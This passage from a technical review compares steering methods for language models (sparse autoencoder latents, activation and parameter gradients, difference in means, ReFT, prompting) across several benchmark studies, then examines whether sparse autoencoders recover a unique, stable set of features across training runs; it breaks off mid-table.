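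The 100-fold gain suggests that nearly all of the measured SAE effect in GPT-2-Small came from a very small share of the cases. If the removed cases had an average effect of zero or more, removing them could multiply the average by 100 only if at most 1% of the cases remained. The removed cases could have had a negative average, but this is unlikely because the researchers kept the best coefficient for each sentence. With 180 or 480 targets, 1% is about two or five targets. An average that rests on so few could change a great deal with a new sample, and so could the ratio between two experiments that used different samples.

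When Arad et al. and Wang et al. selected latents by their effect on the output, steering scores rose by a factor of at most 2.5. They graded generated text on a scale with a fixed maximum, whereas a relative change in probability has no maximum, so the factors are not directly comparable. Still, in all three studies, an average over unselected latents understates the effect of the useful ones.

The choice of metric also affects how the models compare. After filtering, Gong and colleagues ran a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B. The three models differed greatly in weighted cosine similarity, but for strongly interfering latents they all had similar gains in weighted overlap, of about a hundredfold.

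Some of the gradients' advantage may be real. Latents in early layers often respond to a concept without making the model produce it, and the averages include every layer. A true logit gradient reflects all the computation between its layer and the output, so it would be less likely to point in a direction that has little effect on the output. The tenfold figure doesn't separate this advantage from the effects of differences in selection, samples and measurement.

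### Accuracy loss as a side effect

The comparison also does not account for damage to the model. The researchers limited the coefficients to avoid severe disruption, but within that limit they kept whichever value moved the output furthest toward the target.

Gong and colleagues measured side effects separately, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with gradient vectors that promote place names. They expected the original strengths to impair the model substantially, so they cut them to a quarter. They then tested each of 174 vectors on 500 questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

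Accuracy without steering was 77.2%. It fell with 149 of the vectors and rose with 25, and the average loss was 2.77%. If that figure is in percentage points, it is about 14 more wrong answers out of 500. The researchers had measured the vectors' effects at full strength, where the loss could be much larger.

A few vectors lowered accuracy by less than 1% and still changed the output noticeably. With one of them, "Paris" reached a probability of 0.13 after "She always dreamed of owning a small cafe in" and replaced "her" as the third most likely word. The test did not include SAE directions, so we cannot tell from it which kind of vector lowers accuracy less for the same effect.

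## What do controlled comparisons of steering methods find?

The tenfold comparison used different latents and coefficients for its two kinds of vector. A controlled comparison gives every method the same examples and scores all the results the same way. Drechsel and Herbold ran one on ten language models of 70 million to 9 billion parameters, including Pythia-70M and GPT-2, the two models used in the tenfold comparison.

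### Six vectors from the same examples

Each of the study's 15 tasks consists of texts that stop just before a word, with the right word and an alternative given for each text. After a sentence about a man called Carl, for example, the right word might be "he" and the alternative "she". Other tasks involve the continent a city is in or the language of a text. Five are puzzles whose answer depends only on the prompt. In one, the prompt is "k1 = red; k2 = blue; k1 =" and the answer is "red". In another, Carl and Maria leave a building, Carl gives something to someone, and the answer is "Maria".

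The researchers computed three signals for the right word and for the alternative:

- The *activation* at the word itself, once it is part of the text.
- The *activation gradient*, which is the gradient of the word's loss, −log p, with respect to the activation one position earlier. This is a token gradient with the sign reversed.
- The *parameter gradient*, which is the gradient of the same loss with respect to the model's weights. Adding a multiple of it edits the weights, so the change persists without any intervention while the model runs.

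They turned each signal into a vector with a contrastive mean. If F_i is the signal for the right word in example i and A_i is the signal for the alternative,

d = (1/N) Σ o_i (F_i − A_i)

where o_i is +1 or −1 and makes every difference point the same way. For a direction from male to female, o_i is +1 when the right word is "she" and −1 when it is "he". With activations, d is the familiar difference in means.

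With activation gradients, part of the formula cancels. Both words follow the same text, so their log-probability gradients contain the same softmax term, and subtracting one from the other leaves only the logit gradients:

∇(−log p_F) − ∇(−log p_A) = g_A − g_F

Apart from the sign, d is therefore the average difference between two token gradients. At the position where the researchers computed the gradients, a small step along this difference widens the average gap between the two words' logits as much as any step of equal length can. But they added the vector at every position up to that point, so this guarantee doesn't quite apply to their experiment.

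The comparison also includes a learned alternative to the contrastive mean for each signal, making six methods in all. This alternative works like an SAE with a single latent. An encoder turns the signal S into one number, z = tanh(w · S + b), and a decoder predicts the difference between the two words' signals from z.

The comparison used SAEs that other groups had already trained. In each layer, a latent's score was its mean value on the target class, minus its mean value on the other classes, minus the absolute value of its mean on neutral text. The steering direction was the decoder direction of the highest-scoring latent.

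### Scoring detection and intervention

The detection score is the lowest of four numbers. Two are AUROCs, where an AUROC is the probability that a random example of the class scores higher than a random example from a comparison group (0.5 is chance). One AUROC compares the class with neutral text, and the other compares it with the rival class that is hardest to distinguish from it. The remaining two numbers are the shares of neutral examples and of rival examples that the method correctly rejects at a fixed threshold. A vector for "female" that is active on every pronoun would get a low score, even if it separated pronouns perfectly from neutral text. For tasks without rival classes, the score is the lower of the two numbers for neutral text.

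The intervention score is the average of two changes in the probability of the target word t:

Int = (ΔP⁺ + ΔP⁻) / 2

ΔP⁺ is how much steering toward the target word t raises its probability, and ΔP⁻ is how much steering away from t lowers it. Suppose steering toward "she" raises its average probability from 0.10 to 0.30 in texts where "he" is right, and steering away from "she" lowers it from 0.60 to 0.50 in texts where "she" is right. The score is the average of the two changes, 0.15, or 15 percentage points. For SAE latents, both changes come from texts where the target word is right.

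The researchers tried 31 strengths, from 0.00001 to 100,000, and chose the best using separate examples. A strength qualified only if the model's fluency on neutral text stayed at 99% or more of its value without steering. They define fluency as 1/(1 + L), where L is the average loss per token. If L is 3 without steering, fluency is 0.25 and may fall to 0.2475, so the loss may rise only to about 3.04. Chalnev and colleagues scaled their vectors to raise the loss by 0.5, more than ten times that increase.

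### Activations detect best and gradients intervene best

Over all tasks and models, mean activations had the best detection scores and mean parameter gradients had the best intervention scores. Interventions with mean activation gradients were about twice as strong as those with mean activations, so most of the benefit of gradients does not depend on editing the weights. In pairwise comparisons across tasks, Drechsel and Herbold could not distinguish mean activation gradients from the two parameter-gradient methods on intervention, at least for vectors that run from one class to another.

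For gradients, the learned single-latent versions were not worth the extra computation, because they were worse at detection than the simple averages and usually no better at intervention. For activations, learning the vector made detection worse but intervention better. A hybrid that detects with activations and intervenes with parameter gradients beat most of the learned versions but did not consistently beat the simple averages.

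The paper's appendix has scores for eight of the tasks in five of the models. The table shows the intervention scores averaged over those tasks, in percentage points of probability.

| Steering vector | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Qwen-3.5-2B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activations | 1.6 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Mean activation gradients | 3.3 | 8.1 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
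| Mean parameter gradients | 4.5 | 10.7 | 17.4 | 19.4 | 18.7 | 14.1 |
| SAE latent | 2.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 5.4 |

Activation gradients beat SAE latents in every model, by a factor of about 2.3 on average, 1.3 in Pythia-70M and 1.6 in GPT-2. No model came close to the tenfold gap reported by Gong and colleagues. Their tasks and measure were different, so this does not refute their result, but it suggests that the gap is not generally that large in these models.

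Most of the remaining gap comes from two of the eight tasks, the "k1 = red" puzzle and the "Carl and Maria" puzzle.

| Steering vector | The two puzzles | The other six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activations | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Mean activation gradients | 26.1 | 8.0 |
| Mean parameter gradients | 30.1 | 8.8 |
| SAE latent | 2.1 | 6.5 |

Activation gradients are about twelve times as strong as SAE latents on the puzzles, but only about 1.2 times as strong on tasks such as gender, religion and nationality, where SAE latents also outperform mean activations. The gap may be larger on the puzzles because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. Averaging over many prompts cancels the parts of the gradients that favour particular names or colours, and may leave a direction that affects which item the model copies. An SAE's dictionary of concepts may have no single latent with that effect.

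Part of the score on the puzzles could also reflect damage. A vector that made the model worse at copying from its prompt would lower the probability of the right answer, which counts as successful steering away from it. The fluency rule might not catch this, because the neutral text for these tasks is ordinary prose. Another puzzle shows the problem most clearly. The prompt lists someone's replies as "yes yes yes", and the next word should be "yes". In Pythia-70M, the parameter-gradient vector lowered the probability of "yes" by 0.78 when steering away but raised it by only 0.11 when steering toward it. (The probability may have started too high to rise much further.)

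The SAE figures are less certain than the others because the appendix lists two sets of them. For gender in Pythia-70M, for example, the SAE's intervention score is 13.1 points in one set and 7.8 in the other. The second set supports a similar conclusion. Over the ten Pythia-70M tasks that are not puzzles, SAE latents average 3.6 points. Activation gradients average 3.8 when the researchers build a separate vector for each class and score it on the same kind of texts as the SAE latents.

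On some tasks, no method worked. In one, the correct answer is a French word in a French sentence, and the alternative is its English or German translation. Mean activations detected the language with scores of 0.91 to 0.99 in the five models, but none of the four vectors in the tables changed the probability by more than 1.4 points.

### Layers and latents chosen for detection

For the contrastive means and the SAEs, Drechsel and Herbold compared each single layer with all layers together, kept the option that *detected* the class best on validation examples, and steered there. They chose a single layer in 93% of cases.

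This choice affected the methods very differently. The table shows the average change when switching from all layers to the single layer that was best at detection.

| Steering vector | Change in detection | Change in intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activations | +9.5 points | −2.8 points |
| Mean activation gradients | +20.7 | +7.2 |
| Mean parameter gradients | +14.3 | +1.3 |
| SAE latent | +5.3 | −2.0 |

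Using a single layer instead of all layers widens the gap in intervention between activation gradients and mean activations by about 10 points. The twofold advantage of activation gradients largely disappears when all layers are used. The advantage of parameter gradients does not depend in this way on how many layers are used.

The researchers never chose a layer by its effect on the output, so the study does not show how strongly each vector can steer from its own best layer. Choosing layers by that effect might help mean activations and SAE latents more than gradients, because the first two lost strength under the detection rule.

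The same problem affects the choice of latents. In their main experiment, Drechsel and Herbold chose the latent that responded best to the target word once the word was in the text. Choosing latents at the position just before the word raised the average intervention score over all ten models from 0.050 to 0.075. The gain was large in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B and absent in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. Neither method selected latents by their effect on the output. Combining up to 128 latents instead of one made only a modest difference.

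Even 0.075 is well below the scores of the gradient methods. However, the test favours gradients, because the intervention score is the change in the probability of a word, and the gradients are computed from the log-probability of that same word (or of its first token, if it has several). Mean activations and SAE latents are not computed from that probability. The strict fluency rule also keeps the steps small, which is where a gradient's advantage is guaranteed.

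### Activations before and after the answer

Mean activations have another disadvantage in this design. Drechsel and Herbold read them at the target word, after it has appeared, but a steering vector has to act before the model writes that word. They could not read the activations one position earlier, because the difference in means is zero until the two texts differ.

Ye and colleagues show how much the choice of text from which activations are taken, and the positions at which they are read, can matter. They varied both while searching the same range of layers and strengths each time. Their 20 targets included mentioning cats or coffee, sounding angry, using many emojis, refusing requests and giving nonsensical answers. They steered instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a fourth model judged whether each output was readable and showed the target behaviour.

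For the emoji target, the first kind of source text was an instruction to answer every question with many emojis, followed by a question. The second was an answer full of emojis, without the instruction. The third contained both the instruction and the answer. The table gives the success rate averaged over the three models and up to five ways of turning activations into a vector.

| Source of the activations | Last token | Average over all tokens |
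|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source for a steering vector was generally the last token of the prompt, which captures the model's state just before it starts to follow the instruction and so includes no example of the behaviour. Averaging over finished answers, a common method, did worst. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, since averaging over the instruction, question and answer did slightly better than using the last token of the prompt (0.527 against 0.506).

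To separate the two explanations, Ye and colleagues wrote source texts that stop just before the target appears. One for dogs ends with "Before bed, I like to settle down with my". When they put an instruction and three worked examples before such a text, the final activation gave the best results in all three models. Activations taken after the target had appeared gave much weaker results. The researchers argue that the earlier activations represent what the model is about to do, and that later ones record what it has said.

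An activation from just before the answer also contains a lot that is unrelated to the target, such as the question and the chat formatting. So the researchers ran the last part of the text on its own and subtracted its activation from the original. This worked better than using the original activation alone or subtracting an ordinary contrasting example.

In this experiment, the best source beat the worst by a factor of 2.4, about as large as the gap between activation gradients and mean activations in the earlier experiment. Some of the weakness of mean activations may therefore come from where the researchers read them, rather than from using activations instead of gradients. The two experiments differ too much to say how much of the gap this explains.

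### AxBench and generated text

Getting a model to write about the Golden Gate Bridge takes more than raising the probability of the next word. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on answers of up to 128 tokens. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

The concepts came from automatic labels for SAE latents, so each one already had a latent. For methods that learn from examples, the researchers built 144 texts per concept. Half were answers GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary answers from the Gemma model itself. The detection test also included difficult negative examples that used a word with several meanings in a sense unrelated to the concept.

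Steering was tested with ten instructions per concept and 14 strengths. The best strength was chosen on five of the instructions, and the reported score comes from the other five. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's three grades described earlier, with a maximum of 2.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
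| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The prompting row shows the results of putting an instruction to include the concept, written by another language model, before the user's request. Prompting beat every steering vector. Its score rose from about 0.7 in the smaller Gemma to about 1.07 in the larger one, while SAE scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. Fine-tuning the model on the examples came second, averaging 0.62 to 0.74 depending on the technique.

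Of the comparisons here, the two SAE rows show most clearly that better detection does not necessarily mean better steering. When Wu and colleagues replaced the labelled latent with the one that best detected the concept in the training texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The linear probe, a classifier trained on activations, is almost the best detector in the table but one of the worst steering vectors. In Drechsel and Herbold's eight-task comparison, a probe similarly detected slightly better than mean activations but had almost no steering effect on many tasks.

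AxBench did not test token gradients as steering vectors. Its two gradient methods, which score how much each token contributes to a classifier's decision, appear only in the detection test, where they did worse than chance. The closest steering methods it tested use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the example answers more likely.

Of all the vectors, ReFT-r1 had the best score (0.543) and the supervised steering vector had the worst (0.026). Both optimise the probability of the answers, but ReFT-r1 also has to detect the concept, and during training it sets the strength of the intervention from how strongly the text activates its vector. The scale of the vectors may be another reason for the difference. The researchers fixed the length of every learned vector at 1 except the supervised steering vector, which they found hard to steer with at that length.

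### Replies on behalf of SAEs

AxBench takes each SAE latent's concept from its automatic label, so a poor label can make the latent look bad. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the weak SAE results, and note that the labels tend to describe single tokens rather than broader ideas. For the smaller Gemma, they had to use SAEs trained on the base model because nobody had released any for the instruction-tuned version. Choosing latents by their output score is one way to address these problems.

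*Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, instead replaced the labels with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each tag, such as "baseball", it finds latents that are active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and seldom active in other posts. It drops tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then keeps the 50 best matches from each forum.

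On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several of the eleven forums steered about as well as LoRA, a common low-compute fine-tuning method, which scored about 0.6 on the same model in AxBench. Prompting still worked better. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from the match between latents and tags.

The LoRA and SAE scores are not directly comparable, because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts, whereas the SAE scores cover only topics for which the SAE has a latent that fits well. The Stack Exchange topics also seem to be easier, because prompting scored higher on them. SAE steering scored nearly as high as prompting on the judge's grade for the concept alone, which is better evidence that the new labels describe what the latents do.

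Wu and colleagues report choosing the steering strength separately for each concept in AxBench, although the reply describes AxBench as using one strength for all latents. The reply also chose a separate strength for each latent, but it used 20 instructions with repeated cross-validation, while Wu and colleagues used only five instructions, so the reply's strengths were probably better tuned.

The judge may be too strict. *Steering LLMs?* gives examples of text on the right topic, or a closely related one, that received a concept grade of 0. A zero on any one grade makes the whole score zero, so such mistakes could considerably lower the average for methods that express a concept loosely.

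### SAE latents against activation differences

The difference in means is a natural comparison for an SAE latent, since both are directions in activation space computed without gradients of the output. Neither has consistently performed better in the results so far.

In AxBench, the difference in means scored 0.239 on average, against 0.165 for the SAE. It did better on about 59% of the concepts, counting ties as half. Its scores were about 1.7 times those of the SAE at the earlier layer of each model, but only 1.1 to 1.2 times at the later layers. This fits the finding that SAE latents with a strong effect on the output are more common late in the model.

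In Drechsel and Herbold's eight-task comparison, the two methods scored almost the same, at 5.5 and 5.4 points. SAE latents scored higher on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B and lower on Qwen-3.5-2B and Mistral-7B. Over all 15 tasks and ten models, SAE latents had the lowest average of any method. In Luo and colleagues' experiments on refusal, the best method depended on whether they applied the difference in means at one layer or at all layers.

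AxBench and the eight-task comparison both used difference in means in less than its best form. AxBench computes the vector by averaging activations over all tokens of answers that contain the concept even though the instruction did not ask for it. Ye and colleagues got their worst results from vectors built from similar sources. The SAE latents were also weaker than they could have been, because the researchers chose them by their labels or by how well they detected the concept.

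The choice between the two methods may depend more on whether a researcher has examples of the concept and whether the SAE has a latent for it. In the emotion task, some models' SAEs had no latent that distinguished positive words from negative ones.

### Why the rankings differ

The studies agree that a vector that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer well. They also agree that an SAE latent chosen by its label or by how well it detects a concept is a weak steering vector compared with the best ones made from labelled examples. The studies sometimes rank the other methods differently, and their designs explain most of these conflicts.

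In AxBench, ReFT-r1 is among the best detectors, with an AUROC of 0.938, while SAE latents score 0.695. Drechsel and Herbold's eight-task comparison reverses the order, with average detection scores of about 0.56 for ReFT-r1 and 0.81 for SAE latents. They chose latents using labelled examples rather than the latents' own labels, which raises SAE detection to 0.917 even in AxBench. To score well in their comparison, a method must also reject rival classes, which ReFT-r1 doesn't learn to do because its training data contains none.

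ReFT-r1 steers well in both studies. It averages about 12.5 points on the eight tasks, the same as mean activation gradients, and is the best vector in AxBench. Its training uses gradients of the output over whole answers, not just the next word. This is some evidence that output gradients are also useful for longer text, though ReFT-r1 takes many optimisation steps and a token gradient takes only one.

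The comparison between gradients and SAE latents may depend most on how much damage each study allows. AxBench accepts any strength as long as the judge's grades stay high. Drechsel and Herbold stop when fluency on neutral text has fallen by 1%. An SAE direction that needs high strength to have an effect could do well under the first rule and badly under the second, while a gradient could lose its advantage as strength increases. None of these four studies evaluated averaged token gradients on text generation, where higher strengths would be possible.

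## Do sparse autoencoders recover a unique set of features?

An SAE's dictionary is identifiable only if the data and the training objective determine it uniquely. Otherwise, a second training run might produce a different decoder direction for the same concept, or no latent for it at all.

### Why reconstruction is not enough

Let D be the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, and f the list of latent values. Ignoring the bias, the SAE's reconstruction is Df. For any invertible matrix R,

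Df = (DR⁻¹)(Rf)

so a second dictionary, DR⁻¹, gives exactly the same reconstruction with the latent values Rf. If R is a rotation, this means that reconstruction error cannot tell a dictionary from a rotated version of it.

Sparsity can sometimes favor one dictionary over others that reconstruct the data equally well. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and every data point lies at distance 1 along one of two perpendicular axes. (For simplicity, latent values may be negative.) If the dictionary consists of these axes, a point has coordinates such as (1, 0), and its L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values, is 1. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, both coordinates of the same point become 0.71 in size, and the penalty rises to 1.41. For a turn of θ, the penalty is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is above 1 unless the turned axes line up with the original ones, so the true axes give the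 lowest penalty.

Now suppose the points are spread evenly around a circle. Turning the axes lowers the penalty for some points and raises it for others, but the average is 4/π, or about 1.27, at every angle. Every training run therefore finds the same plane, but which pair of axes it ends up with depends on where it started.

### How sparse, and how much overlap?

A real dictionary has many more directions than dimensions, so even a fixed dictionary may allow several ways to build the same activation. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a condition that rules this out. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that they have a weighted sum of zero in which not all the weights are zero. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation can have two different representations with at most m active latents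 each. Subtracting one such representation from the other would give a weighted sum of zero using at most 2m directions, so the spark would have to be 2m or less.

Nobody can compute the spark of a large dictionary in a reasonable time, so researchers often use the overlap between directions instead. If μ is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions, a classical result guarantees a unique representation when

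m < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

With μ = 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five active latents. Among 16,384 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of about 0.035 or more. This puts a lower limit on μ, so the guarantee can cover at most 14 active latents, while SAEs for GPT-2 often use 64.

Less demanding conditions exist, but according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whether SAEs' learned dictionaries satisfy them is poorly understood. The paper also notes that the theory concerns the best sparse representation of each activation, which an SAE's simple encoder may be unable to compute even when the dictionary is correct.

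Most theorems about whether the data determine the dictionary itself assume that sparse features generated the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites two recent results for SAEs. One proves that SAEs recover the true features when these are extremely sparse and no two have a positive cosine similarity. The other shows that only the true features minimise an approximation of the loss that is valid when the features are sparse enough. It is unclear whether language model activations meet such conditions. Even if the loss has a unique minimum, training may not reach it.

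### A test with known features

Researchers can check recovery directly if they generate the activations themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents, 20 active at a time, to match the data.

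When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in fixing the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number for each input.

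TopK found the true dictionary, so the activations contained enough information to identify it. The other SAEs therefore failed because of their objectives or training, not because the data were ambiguous. The result also shows how conservative the classical guarantee is, since it would cover at most five active latents here.

Real features differ greatly in how common they are. When the researchers imitated this, with some features active on 6% of inputs and others on a few in a million, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Unlike real features, the features in this experiment were independent of one another.

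### Same data, different random start

Researchers have no list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against, but they can train several SAEs and compare the features each one learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each for a feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights.

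Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Adding more runs increased the number of latents with a counterpart, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight.

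The threshold is fairly generous, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. It still excludes accidental matches, because two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description could predict quite accurately which passages would activate the latent (a score of 0.865 out of 1). The latent it was matched with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but a researcher who trains only one SAE will probably miss some interpretable latents that another run would have found.

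Two SAE runs shared fewer latents when the dictionary was larger or when more latents were active at once. They shared more when training lasted longer. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across runs than TopK SAEs did.

The last result fits earlier work. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that standard L1 SAEs on GPT-2 learned similar features from different random starts, but SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output probabilities did not. Many different dictionaries can apparently lead to the same output. SAEs trained to preserve the activations of later layers as well again learned similar features.

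### What changes between runs

A low share of matching latents could mean that each run finds different parts of what the model represents, or that runs describe the same parts in different ways. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with that latent's decoder direction was at least 0.7.

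The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the SAEs were smaller, came from the residual stream instead of a feed-forward block, and did not have to match on their encoder vectors. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. (Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size.)

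These shares vary widely between models and layers. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, 0.5% of latents were unstable, compared with 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

In the main experiment, individual unstable latents had little effect. The researchers switched off groups of latents, decoded the rest, and passed the result to the later layers. Switching off unstable latents affected reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. Each unstable latent is active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but the unstable group was four times as large, so it still had more activations in total.

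Descriptions of unstable latents typically concern spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", while stable latents more often respond to phrases or to the role of a word, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones.

Individual unstable latents changed between runs, but their directions were not random and lay in largely the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of these directions, which is roughly the number of dimensions they fill. Unstable latents filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, while equally large sets of stable latents filled about 620. The main directions of the space spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs.

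This is the plane example on a larger scale. The researchers illustrated it with a synthetic set of 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in random directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition can guarantee a unique representation only when a single latent is active, but eight were active in this experiment. In nearly every run, TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features that pointed in random directions. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the plane itself matched across SAEs far better than chance.

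Even there, the activations held some information about the 20 true directions. The researchers took examples with one active unstable latent, subtracted the contributions of the stable latents, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's latents were. But this method required knowing how many features lay in the plane, which nobody knows for a real model.

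The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the synthetic model. A random 450-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would capture about 59% of a vector's squared length. Some of the agreement between runs could also come from the SAEs all reconstructing the same activations, which vary more in some directions than in others. The researchers say that the mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

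### How dictionary size changes the features

The researcher also has to choose the number of latents, and no number is obviously correct. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature is made up of others).

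Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding latents to it from a larger one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the new latent duplicates it.

In one comparison on GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. For example, one latent was active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the closest latents in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so small SAEs are incomplete.

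Larger SAEs also show feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a smaller SAE becomes several narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Latents can also merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, with two active for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so that only one is active. This lowers the L1 penalty. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions and each is present with strength 1, the penalty is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with one latent along the diagonal. But the combined latents no longer show that colour and shape are separate.

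Leask and colleagues looked for merged latents by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE used about four of its 2,304 latents to describe each of the 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with "E". Given such a list of parts, a language model picked the matching latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

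The parts also resembled latents from ordinary SAEs similar in size to the meta-SAE, which suggests that large SAEs partly recombine what small ones contain. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts listed for "Einstein" don't fully account for it. The study covers two small models and no very large SAEs.

Absorption is a related problem. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an SAE with one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". The sparsity penalty discourages activating both on "lion", so the decoder direction for "lion" can come to include the information that the word starts with L. The general latent then stays off on "lion", even though it should be on. Its label looks right but has exceptions that a researcher would not expect.

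Absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason runs differ. Paulo and Belrose note that longer training makes absorption more common, yet in their experiments longer training made runs more alike. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was designed mainly for the residual stream.

### SAEs on random networks

An SAE might also find interpretable latents that reflect the text rather than anything the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The models had from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

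A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them. For the larger models, the scores on this task were similar whether the network was trained or random. In a control, a trained model received a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

One explanation, suggested by the control, is that a random network still starts from the same vector each time a given word appears, so an SAE can easily learn a latent for that word. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained model, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if the model builds up more abstract concepts. In random networks, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens, a difference that the interpretability score did not detect.

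Agreement between runs did distinguish the trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many latents still had convincing descriptions. So the text and the architecture alone cannot explain the stable latents in the trained model.

### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. Most of their experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they froze the encoder vectors instead. In a third, they let the decoder directions change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

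The table shows two of the tests. The editing test swaps latent values between two words, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same.

| SAE | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
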